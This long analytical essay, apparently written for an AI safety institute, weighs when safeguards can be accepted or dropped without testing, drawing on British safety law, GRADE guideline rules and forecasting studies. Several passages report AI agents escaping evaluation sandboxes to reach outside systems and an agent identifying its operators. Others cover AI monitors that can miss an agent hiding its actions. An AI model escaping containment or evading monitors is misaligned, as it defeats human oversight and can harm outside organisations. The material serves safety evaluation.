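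A red-team member who attacks a classifier every day can learn to judge which attacks will work, because she finds out within seconds whether each prompt got through and can then try a variation. After thousands of attempts, her hunch that a familiar trick will beat a similar classifier deserves some trust. It deserves less when the developer changes the model or attackers invent a new kind of trick, because the patterns she learnt may no longer hold. Someone who only watches the classifier's record of blocked requests gets much worse feedback, because the record leaves out the harmful requests that got through and can look excellent while attacks succeed.

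Judgements about whether the access logs deter employees from stealing the weights fail both conditions. A security manager may work for 20 years without seeing a confirmed attempt. If no theft is discovered, the logs may have deterred a thief, no employee may have wanted to steal anything, or somebody may have stolen the weights unnoticed. The manager can't tell these cases apart, so long experience adds very little skill. The institute can still accept the logs because they are cheap, but the specialists' 95% is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

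Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some tasks and unskilled at closely related ones, which they call fractionated expertise. The red-team member may predict well whether a prompt will get past the classifier but have no special insight into how many people would use a forbidden answer to build a weapon. Her confidence doesn't reliably show her or the institute where her skill ends, because people often feel just as sure of an unskilled judgement as of a skilled one. The institute should ask how often she has made this exact kind of judgement and found out whether she was right.

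Replacing weak judgement with a formula sometimes helps. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which statistical predictions were more accurate than professionals' predictions in about half the studies and less accurate in eight. Such formulas need many similar cases, a measurable outcome, and fairly stable conditions, and there is no such record for attempted thefts of AI models. For a safeguard like the logs, Kahneman and Klein's "premortem" is more practical. The team imagines that the safeguard has already failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. This can bring out doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves, and possible failures that the institute's risk model omits.

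### How well have AI experts predicted AI?

Forecasts about AI can be checked later, so they show how well experts perform. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

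A later panel of experts made a similar mistake. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

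This is one small test. A reader pointed out below the article that the score came from 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI system had solved before. That weakens the case for a sudden jump, but the experts were predicting the best single system's score, and they were badly wrong. They had made the same error on three other benchmarks in an earlier study.

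The average forecast also hides much disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An institute that records only the panel's median loses the information it needs to judge whether a test could resolve a disagreement.

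Even forecasting specialists can misdescribe their own survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its LEAP panel what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress in 2030 as rapid. It then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out the difference. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even if none of them thought rapid progress likely. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) notes that the institute then corrected the wording of its report.

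Experts who underestimate AI progress may also overestimate how long a safeguard will last. A specialist who expects attackers' tools to improve slightly over the next year, when they will improve a lot, will probably overestimate how well a classifier will stop those attackers. A statement such as "this protection will be enough until 2028" deserves particular suspicion because it depends directly on the kind of forecast that experts have got wrong.

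But these errors don't show that experts overrate safeguards in general. Better AI can also help defenders, for example by improving the classifier. Someone can misjudge next year's benchmark scores and still know which of two filters is harder to fool today. For some safeguards, the speed of AI progress hardly matters. For example, a specialist estimating how many employees would steal from their company is mainly judging how people behave. Nobody has checked such estimates against what employees actually do.

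The institute can keep the two kinds of judgement apart by asking specialists about a stated level of capability instead of a date. It might ask, "If attackers could run an AI system that finds and tests 10,000 new prompts a day, what share of attempts would this classifier stop?" A specialist can answer without guessing when such a system will arrive. The institute can then test whether such a system exists yet and, once tests show that it does, stop relying on answers that assumed weaker attackers.

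## When can a safeguard be accepted because it is standard practice?

The specialists are confident in the access logs partly because logging is standard practice in computer security. Common use is weaker evidence than a test, since a whole field can copy the same mistake. But a regulator who demanded new evidence for every standard precaution would have little time to examine unusual ones. British workplace inspectors and medical guideline panels face this problem too, and both have rules for accepting a practice without new evidence.

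### The workplace rule

British law requires employers to reduce many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means weighing each risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. Few employers could do that calculation for every ladder and machine guard, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, often accepts good practice instead. Good practice means safeguards that a field or its regulator accepts as appropriate without fresh proof in each case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) adds that the practice must be relevant to the case and that the employer must apply it properly.

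Good practice can come from HSE guidance, standards bodies, trade federations, or unwritten custom if it is well defined and established. Approved codes of practice carry the most legal weight. An employer who follows such a code has complied with the law on the matters it covers. If an employer ignored the code, a court will find them at fault unless they show that they complied with the law in some other way.

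HSE accepts a widely used practice as good practice only if it is satisfied that the practice takes account of costs, benefits and the level of control achieved, and that its scope is clear. The practice should also remove the hazard or control it physically at source as far as possible, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. An employer who prefers a different method must show that it leaves no more risk than good practice would.

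HSE may ask for more when a single event could harm many people and good practice does not fully cover the circumstances. The employer must then review what accidents could happen, follow whatever good practice applies, look for further measures that would reduce the risk, and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* also links full demonstrations to unusual work, where good practice is not yet established, and to sites such as nuclear plants where a disaster is possible. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* warns inspectors that relevant good practice may not exist for some of these hazards.

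When the consequences could be severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. In the invented example, a provider might argue that serious harm from theft should happen only once in 400 years. An inspector following HSE's approach would be more persuaded by a working limit on how fast data can leave the network.

### The medical rule

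Medical panels usually collect the studies on a question, rate how certain the evidence is, and then issue a strong or weak recommendation. Many use a method from the GRADE Working Group, an international group of researchers. GRADE also allows a "good practice statement", a recommendation that a panel makes without formally rating the evidence. *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of telling patients about other treatments when they are considering opioids for chronic pain, since it would be absurd not to tell them.

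A panel that wants to make such a statement should first ask five questions:

- Is the statement clear, and does it say what to do?
- Is it necessary, because clinicians might otherwise fail to do this?
- Will it do much more good than harm, counting all the later consequences?
- Would collecting and summarising the evidence be a poor use of the panel's limited time and energy?
- Is there a clear written rationale that connects the indirect evidence to the advice?

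The question about limited time applies only when strong evidence exists but is tedious to assemble. Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder. Doctors should watch these patients for signs of excess glucocorticoid, a steroid hormone, although no study has compared watching with not watching. Good evidence shows that the signs are fairly common, that patients suffer if doctors miss them, and that treatment helps, and together these facts support watching. If watching required many extra visits or an expensive test, the benefit would be less clear and the panel should review the evidence formally.

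A familiar treatment can still need a formal review when doctors use it on new patients. One panel strongly recommended drugs for severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. Good evidence shows that such drugs help other adults over long periods, and that evidence is easy to find and summarise. But it is debatable whether the benefit extends to a shorter treatment during pregnancy, so Guyatt and colleagues say the panel needed a formal review. Many AI safeguards raise the same problem, because developers borrow them from ordinary computer security and use them against a new kind of threat.

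Panels do not always say when they are relying on this kind of judgement. Dewidar, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) examined 3,726 pieces of advice in COVID-19 guidelines, according to an abstract on the health information forum HIFA. They judged that 2,375 (64%) qualified as good practice statements, but the guidelines' developers had labelled only 27 of them that way. Another five statements carried the label without meeting the criteria. Readers usually couldn't tell which advice had been through an evidence review and which the panel had thought obvious.

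Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, argues for replacing the category. She objects that a panel can't know that a practice does much more good than harm without formally reviewing the evidence, and that "poor use of time" is a subjective standard. Some panels review the evidence, find it weak, and then issue a good practice statement because they already believed in the treatment. Norris also thinks that a panel's deadline and budget should never determine how it classifies its advice.

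An institute that can't afford to test a safeguard still has to decide whether to accept it. A lack of money can justify deciding without a test, but not recording the safeguard as well supported. The record should instead say that the institute accepted the safeguard on judgement and why.

Dewidar, Akl and Morgano, with other members of the GRADE group, updated the rule in 2026. They kept the five questions and divided the statements by whether they rest on ethics and human rights, essential principles and practices, or established scientific evidence. This division would be useful for AI. An institute might support whistleblower protection because employees should be able to report danger without losing their jobs. That is a good reason to require the protection, but it doesn't show how much harm the protection prevents, so the protection gets no credit for reducing harm.

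### Access logs and an AI monitor

Suppose the provider in the invented example also develops AI agents and wants to rely on an AI monitor. The monitor is a second model that reads what an agent does as it works and stops it if it appears to leave its task. GRADE's questions separate this monitor from the access logs:

| Question | Access logs | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and actionable? | Yes, if the rule names the files, the reviewer and the response | Only if the rule states what the monitor sees and when it must stop the agent |
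| Necessary? | Yes, if some providers keep no logs or never read them | Yes, if some developers would run agents without one |
| Much more good than harm? | Probably for investigating theft, uncertain for deterring it | Uncertain, because it may miss dangerous actions or stop harmless ones |
| Evidence a poor use of time? | Yes, for a single provider | No, because tests are practical |
| Written rationale? | Possible for investigation | Incomplete until someone shows that the monitor notices an agent that hides its actions |

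The institute can accept the logs as an aid to investigating theft, but it is not clear that it can accept them as a deterrent. Employees sometimes take confidential files, and a log records who opened them, so an investigator can use it to close the route before somebody uses it again. This benefit is modest because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. Deterrence also depends on what potential thieves believe, and the specialists have almost no evidence about that. The institute should therefore accept the specific claim that logs help investigators, rather than accept "logging" in general.

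HSE's rule leads to a similar result. Theft of files by employees is an old hazard with established precautions, so an inspector would expect logs as a minimum. But the theft of a powerful model could harm many people, and logs are not a physical control at source, so the inspector would also ask about two-person approval and limits on data transfers.

The monitor fails HSE's rule at an earlier point, because it has no settled specification or clear scope. It also fails GRADE's question about time, since researchers already test monitors. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, attacks the internal monitors of leading AI companies to find their weaknesses. Two of the AI judges in Yang's experiment each missed about a tenth of the actions they should have blocked. The provider should test its monitor before relying on it, because the evidence is easy to collect and results so far are mixed.

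### How often is established practice wrong?

Medicine offers a well-known warning against trusting a practice because it is common. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it either worse or no better than a simpler or older alternative. Another 138 supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

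Vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a fractured spinal bone, shows how such mistakes persist. Patients often felt better afterwards, so the operation seemed to work. But when trials compared it with a sham version, patients improved about as much without the cement. A security team could be misled in the same way if it installed a new filter and attacks then fell because attackers had lost interest for an unrelated reason.

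The share of all established practices that are useless may be lower than 40%, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Suppose researchers test 10% of practices and 40% of those fail. If 5% of the untested practices would also fail, the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. If 30% of them would fail, it is 31%. Readers can't tell from the review which case is closer to the truth, because it has no data on untested practices.

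It is also unclear whether we should expect AI safeguards to do better or worse than medical treatments. Some safeguards have simple mechanisms that an engineer can observe directly, such as a closed network connection, whereas a drug's effect on survival may take years to measure. But unlike treatments, safeguards face attackers who study them to find ways around them. Many AI practices are also only a few years old, so their popularity reflects much less experience.

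Even under the pessimistic figure, the provider should still keep the access logs and the institute should still not test them. If the chance that the logs avert 10 units of theft is 60% instead of 95%, their expected benefit falls from 9.5 units to 6, which is still three times their cost of 2. Perfect information about whether they work would be worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit that a test costs. However, the institute should give the logs much less credit for preventing theft.

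### When isolated test environments fail

Developers often test an AI agent's dangerous abilities in a sandbox, which is meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run software they don't trust, so an institute might have accepted them as standard practice, at least until the summer of 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Indian Express reported that the agents had exploited vulnerabilities in their test environment. OpenAI had given the models broader capabilities than usual for the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, after which OpenAI paused some of its training.

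Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. It found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from third-party test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed the incidents to misconfiguration and paused those evaluations while it added safeguards. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

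Three breaches in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate doesn't measure how well the sandboxes work, because most of the agents may never have tried to leave. If 1,000 of them tried, the sandboxes stopped 99.7% of attempts, and if only three tried, the sandboxes stopped none. Anthropic would need to know how many agents tried in order to measure the sandboxes' efficacy.

The institute can learn from the incidents more easily if it separates badly implemented practices from inadequate ones. A sandbox is badly implemented if somebody has left open an outside connection that the specification says should be closed. It is inadequate if the agent gets out even though everything matches the specification. An implementation check can find the open connection, but it will pass the inadequate sandbox.

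An implementation check can reduce escapes caused by configuration errors, but not escapes from correctly configured sandboxes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of sandboxes have a configuration error. An agent that tries to escape succeeds half the time from these sandboxes and 1% of the time from correctly configured ones, so its overall success rate is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.45%. If an implementation check finds and fixes four-fifths of the errors, the rate falls to 1.49%. If a more capable agent can escape from a correctly configured sandbox 10% of the time, the same check lowers its overall success rate only from 12% to 10.4%, so the developer needs a better sandbox.

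Anthropic says its three breaches were failures of implementation. The OpenAI case is harder to classify. If OpenAI knew about the vulnerabilities and hadn't repaired them, it implemented the practice badly. If nobody knew about them, its sandbox was probably inadequate for agents that good at finding flaws. A company can describe almost any failure as a misconfiguration, which protects the reputation of its methods. An investigator could test that explanation by rebuilding the environment exactly as the original specification required and replaying the agent's actions. If the agent still gets out, or if the specification didn't cover the gap, the practice itself was inadequate.

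Even a misconfiguration counts somewhat against the practice, because people make configuration errors in every large computer system. A sandbox that is safe only when configured without error may be good enough for ordinary software, which rarely exploits such errors, but not for an agent with hacking skills. HSE accepts that greater knowledge of a hazard can make an old practice insufficient.

Sandboxes are also practical to test. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to systematically evaluate whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In another AISI experiment, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures. An institute would therefore struggle to argue that testing sandboxes is a waste of time. It should require every developer to use them when testing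 dangerous abilities, but treat the claim that they will hold a highly capable agent as unproven until someone tests it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the incidents by calling established security fundamentals "essential" and warning that detection after the fact would not be enough. These statements are compatible, because a precaution can be necessary everywhere and still be insufficient for the most dangerous cases.

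### How AI practices are becoming standard

AISI was one of two government bodies that tried to establish common practices in October 2026. On 12 October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices that AISI thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. A practice that still needs developing has no record of use, so AISI's support is a reason to try it but not yet a reason to accept it as a safeguard.

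Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has announced planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Such reports could improve judgements about standard practice, because specialists would learn of failures that companies now keep to themselves.

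Four days later, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents. NIST, the national standards institute, developed them with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. The document uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean artificial intelligence, because a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov.

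According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend giving agents access only to what they need, keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and preserving evidence after an incident. These are established ideas in computer security. The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that if a model misbehaves during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, and there is no long record showing which methods solve it. An institute should therefore judge the ten practices one by one, even though they appear in the same official list.

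The agencies count an incident only if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an outsider uses hidden instructions to trick the agent into the same actions, the agencies treat those actions as instructed, so they don't count. A developer who follows the document closely could still be unprepared for outside attackers, and should not cite it as evidence of protection against them.

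Voluntary advice can become nearly compulsory without new evidence that it works. Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to a task force of NIST's AI consortium, predicts in the National Law Review that the ten practices will probably become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Companies would then have a strong legal reason to adopt all of them, whether or not each one reduces harm. In a few years, a survey might show that nearly every developer follows the practices, and an institute could mistake this compliance for independent agreement that they work.

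The agencies also recommend testing the controls on their list, so a company that installed every control and tested none would not be following the document. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, and to work with independent auditors. They also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

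### Conditions for acceptance

Taken together, the two rules and the AI incidents suggest that an institute can accept a safeguard as standard practice if it meets these conditions:

- The harm, the setting and the likely attacker all fall within the scope for which the practice became established.
- The institute can state what the safeguard is supposed to achieve and write down the evidence for each step of the argument.
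- The expected benefit is clearly greater than the cost, including any harm the safeguard causes.
- An affordable test would be unlikely to change the decision.
- The system would still be safe enough if the safeguard turned out not to work.

Multi-factor authentication for ordinary employee accounts probably meets all five conditions. The access logs meet them if the institute relies on the logs mainly to help with investigations. A sandbox for a highly capable hacking agent fails the condition about scope, and often the last condition too, because there may be little else to stop the agent from reaching the internet.

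Accepting a standard practice still requires checking how it was implemented, because the evidence for it comes from places where people carried it out properly. To check the logs, an inspector could open a protected file and see whether the right person receives a record of it. To check a sandbox, an engineer could try to reach an outside address from inside it, and should repeat this for every environment, including those that contractors run. The American agencies recommend similar checks on monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms before a developer restarts agents after an incident. AISI's engineers have used advanced AI models to search their own research platform for misconfigurations, an approach that may make frequent checks cheaper.

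The amount of credit should depend on what happens if the judgement is wrong. In the invented example, theft causes an expected loss of 50 units a year if the logs avert 10 units, so the loss without them would be 60. An institute that tolerates up to 65 units can accept the logs, because the system passes even if they avert nothing. If the limit is 55, the system passes only if the logs avert at least 5 units. Approval would then depend on an unmeasured claim about deterrence, so the institute should require another protection with a measurable effect.

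Small doubts also add up when a provider relies on many accepted practices. If each of ten has an independent 5% chance of being worthless, there is a 40% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the institute won't know which. It could learn how often its judgements fail by testing a few randomly chosen accepted safeguards each year, even though no single test looks worth running. Choosing at random avoids the bias in the medical data, which over-represent doubtful practices. If 20 such tests found no worthless safeguard, the institute could be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of its accepted safeguards were worthless, at least among the kinds it can test.

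## When can a safeguard be dropped without a test?

People use "dropping" for three different decisions. An institute can leave a safeguard off its test list. It can give the safeguard no credit while the provider keeps it running. Or the provider can remove the safeguard, or decline to install it. Suppose that account screening in the invented example really does stop 30% of the attempts that reach it, although nobody has measured this:

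| Decision about account screening | Actual misuses a year | Institute's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it off the test list and credit it with 30% on judgement | 28 | 28 |
| Give it no credit but keep it running | 28 | 40 |
| Remove it | 40 | 40 |

Leaving a safeguard off the test list requires the least justification. It is enough that a test result would probably not change any decision. The access logs are off the list for this reason, although the institute still accepts them as a safeguard.

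Giving a safeguard no credit requires only a lack of good evidence that it works, because a mistake makes the system look more dangerous than it is. But if the limit were 35 misuses a year, such a mistake could mean that the provider had to add protection to a chatbot that already met the limit, or withhold it.

Removing a safeguard can increase harm, so the provider needs a positive reason to think that it does nothing or that its burdens outweigh its benefits. In a now-withdrawn circular, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) told its inspectors that relaxing a control measure "will be exceptional". Its examples of such exceptions were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

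A provider can easily go from giving a safeguard no credit to removing it, even though its effect may be included in another safeguard's measured result. The warning text gets no credit, but it was probably switched on when engineers measured refusal training as stopping 60% of attempts. If the warning averts 10 misuses a year, refusal training alone stops only about 46% of attempts, and removing the warning would raise the total from 28 misuses a year to 38. Before removing a safeguard, the provider should find out which other measurements it may have influenced.

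### Grounds for dropping

One reason to drop a safeguard without a test is that it has no plausible way of working. An output filter can't prevent harm from stolen weights, because the thief runs the model on other computers without the filter. The institute can therefore give the filter zero credit against theft without testing it, but can't conclude that the provider should remove it, because it may work well against misuse by customers. Assessors should also say which necessary step can't happen. Failing to think of a mechanism is much weaker evidence, because assessors can easily overlook one, such as the deterrent effect of logs that nobody can search.

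Another reason to drop a safeguard without a test is that similar safeguards have repeatedly failed. Published defences for AI models have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Suppose five similar filters have all failed, and the institute knows nothing else about a sixth. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the sixth works is (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which is 1/7, or about 14%.

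Suppose a filter has a 1/7 chance of working, would avert 20 units of harm if it worked, and costs 4 units. Its expected benefit is 2.9 units, which is less than its cost, so the provider should not install it on present evidence. An accurate test that cost 1 unit would still be worthwhile, because perfect information would be worth 1/7 × (20 − 4) = 2.3 units. After 20 failures, the chance that the filter works falls to 1/22 and the information is worth only 0.7 units. That is less than the cost of the test, so the institute can also leave the filter off its test list.

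This reasoning depends on how similar the filters are. If the earlier ones all failed because of a weakness that the new one lacks, their record is little evidence of how it will perform. A filter that fails against skilled attackers may also still stop casual ones, who could account for most of the attempts.

A provider might also drop a safeguard because another does the same job better for less, but the weaker one is redundant only if the stronger one already catches everything it would. Suppose the chatbot has a list of banned phrases that would stop half of the attempts that get past the refusals, while the classifier stops 90% of them. Adding the list would halve the number of misuses from 28 to 14 if the two fail independently, but would leave it at 28 if the classifier already catches everything the list would stop. Yang found something close to this complete overlap when an extra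 pack of rules caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed.

Even a fully redundant list might be worth keeping as a backup. If the classifier failed completely, there would be 140 misuses a year with the list and 280 without it. Guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says operators should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably equivalent or better.

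The last ground is that the safeguard would cost more than any plausible benefit. Suppose a provider is considering paying people to read every conversation before the chatbot replies, at a cost of 500 units a year. Misuse by customers causes 28 units of loss, so even perfect readers could not prevent more than that. This is the safest of the four grounds because the provider doesn't have to estimate how good the readers would be. The provider does need a reliable upper limit on the harm. If the other safeguards fail together, the loss is 140 units, still well below 500.

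Under British safety law, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's circular suggested a cost-to-benefit ratio of at least 1 or 2 where the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 where it is close to unacceptable. The readers' cost is 18 times their greatest possible benefit if misuse causes 28 units of loss, and 3.6 times if it causes 140. The warning text costs six times its expected benefit, so under this rule a provider could refuse it when the risk is close to broadly acceptable but not when it is close to unacceptable.

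ONR adds that whether the operator can afford a measure is irrelevant. It also counts only the operator's costs. An AI institute would also have to count the effects on users, because the warning text's main disadvantage is the unnecessary refusals they receive.

### What a useless safeguard costs

Wrongly removing a safeguard can cause harm, but keeping a useless one can weaken support for something better. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) describes an experiment in which policymakers were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could choose a "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented. Their support shifted back towards the tax when they learnt how little the nudge would achieve. A company's board could similarly put off paying for a better classifier because it believes account screening already deals with the problem.

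Giving the safeguard no credit removes this false reassurance from the institute's own estimate, but the safeguard still takes up staff time. If a monitoring tool raises 100 false alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the provider loses almost 17 hours of work a day that could have gone into investigating real attacks.

Safeguards also burden users. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests turns away 10,000 in every million, and the total grows as providers add more filters, as it did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

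A safeguard can create a new danger. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear operators to consider what happens if a safety measure activates when it shouldn't. An AI monitor that wrongly stopped an agent halfway through updating a hospital's records could leave them worse than before.

### Can experts pick out the duds?

Apart from the cost limit and the impossible mechanism, these grounds for dropping a safeguard rely on a forecast of how well it would work. The best evidence on such forecasts comes from behavioural science, where researchers have asked experts to predict the results of trials and then checked the predictions.

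Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested many ways of encouraging exercise at once. Thirty scientists from 15 American universities worked in small teams to design four-week digital programmes for 61,293 members of a gym chain. The researchers randomly assigned members from a single pool and measured the same outcome for everyone, weekly gym visits. The paper's total of 54 programmes includes a comparison group that received no tips or reminders, as Kish (2021) explains in *Huge New Study Identifies Dozens of Ways to Boost Exercise*.

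Of the other 53 programmes, 24 (45%) significantly increased visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one paid members a few extra cents for returning after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and members of the public had forecast the effects but failed to pick out the best programmes. Shaywitz (2022), in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*, quotes the paper as finding "no robust correlations" between forecasts and results. The forecasts were also far too high. In Bowen's reanalysis, the practitioners expected an average of 2.5 extra visits a week, but the real average was about one every six weeks, so a guess of zero for every programme would have been closer.

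If a funder had used forecasts no better than chance to discard half of the 53 programmes, it would on average have lost 12 of the 24 that worked, and it would have had about an even chance of losing the best one.

The gym study is better evidence that forecasters were too optimistic than that they could not rank the programmes. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that each forecaster rated only three programmes, and that each programme received only five forecasts from practitioners and nine from academics. The true effects were also so close together that even the best programme was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. With forecasts and results this noisy, the correlation between them would be low even if the forecasters had some skill.

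A later study of text messages about flu vaccination gave forecasters a fairer task by asking each of them to rate all 22 messages. According to Collins, ordinary people's forecasts correlated at 0.6 with the results, while those of the scientists who had designed the messages showed no correlation. Neither group identified the best message.

Experts did better in DellaVigna and Pope (2018), *Predicting Experimental Results*. Participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under different incentives, and more than 200 academic economists forecast the participants' effort in 15 of the conditions. The average forecast closely matched the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Economists with higher academic rank or experience of similar experiments were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects more accurately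 than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness, which is the skill an institute needs when it decides which safeguards to drop.

The economists also had a good deal of help, because they first saw the results for no payment, a low payment and a high payment. Bowen predicted the results for the other conditions by drawing straight lines between those three, assuming that people cared only about money. This crude method did at least as well as the economists, who had overestimated the psychological effects. They forecast that a two-week delay in payment would lower the average score by 71 points, but it fell by only 25.

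*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined the largest collection of such forecasts, covering 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Specialists in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. The institute should therefore average several independent forecasts and give no extra weight to the specialist who is surest that a safeguard is worthless.

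In a similar test, described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 specialists in natural language processing pairs of research ideas and asked which had performed better in published experiments. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%.

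The individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time. This is weak evidence of consensus, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

The experiment suggests that specialists struggle to choose between two plausible ideas. It doesn't show whether they would recognise a hopeless one, because somebody had thought each of these ideas worth testing. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4% of the same 45, so a model like this could give the institute a cheap but unreliable second opinion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trained smaller models on a similar task, still describes such outcomes as very hard to predict.

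Together, these studies support dropping a safeguard without a test when the average forecast of its effect is far below what would justify its cost. Because forecasters usually overestimate effects, a very low average is more convincing than a very high one. The studies don't support choosing between safeguards that rank close together, such as the 20th and 21st on a list.

### Guarding against wrong rejections

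An institute rarely finds out that it was wrong to reject a safeguard, because nobody collects evidence about the safeguard afterwards. The vaccination study had the same problem. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) reports that scientists submitted more than 30 designs, and that the study's leaders chose nine after considering feasibility, merging similar ideas and forecasting impact themselves. All 22 messages in the chosen designs increased vaccination. That makes the leaders' choices look good, but the designs they rejected were not tested and might have worked just as well.

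A written record makes a rejection easier to correct. Slides summarising an earlier edition of ONR's guide, SFRP's *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector* (2021), call the presentation and discussion of discarded options "imperative for transparency". For each safeguard, the institute could record which kind of dropping it means, why, and what would change its mind:

| Safeguard | Decision | Reason | What would reverse it |
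|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter, against theft | No credit | A thief can run the model without it | A way to make stolen copies unusable without the filter |
| Filter like 20 that failed | Not tested or installed | Its close relatives failed | Evidence that it lacks their shared weakness |
| Banned phrases | Removed | The classifier caught the same attempts | A change to the classifier |
| Reading every conversation | Not installed | It costs far more than all the misuse it could prevent | A much cheaper method, or a much higher estimate of misuse |

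Without the third entry, an engineer who replaced the classifier two years later would have no reason to think about banned phrases.

The institute can also test a small random sample of the safeguards it has rejected, as it can with those it has accepted. Duckworth and Milkman allow for a lottery when organisers choose which ideas to include in a large trial, and the same method would work here. The lottery should cover safeguards that the institute rejected on a forecast. It can leave out those that have an impossible mechanism or cost too much, because a test of efficacy would not change those decisions.

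Suppose the institute has rejected 100 safeguards based on forecasts and tests ten of them at random. If none works, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 26 of the 100 would have worked. If two work, the best estimate is that 20 of the 100 would have worked, with a plausible range of about 3 to 56. Even from this rough result, the institute could conclude that its specialists reject safeguards too readily.

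One objection is that this wastes scarce staff on the least promising safeguards. Even perfect information about the warning text was worth less than a test would cost, and the same would seem true of most safeguards in the sample.

Testing ten of the 100 safeguards that the specialists rejected also tests their judgement, which affects all 100 decisions. Suppose each test costs 1 unit and each working safeguard is worth 7 units after its costs. If only 5% of the rejected safeguards work, ten tests find 0.5 working safeguards on average, worth 3.5 units, so the institute loses 6.5 units. If 30% work, ten tests find three on average, worth 21 units, so the institute gains 11. It then has good reason to test the other 90, where it would expect to find 27 more working safeguards and gain another 99 units.

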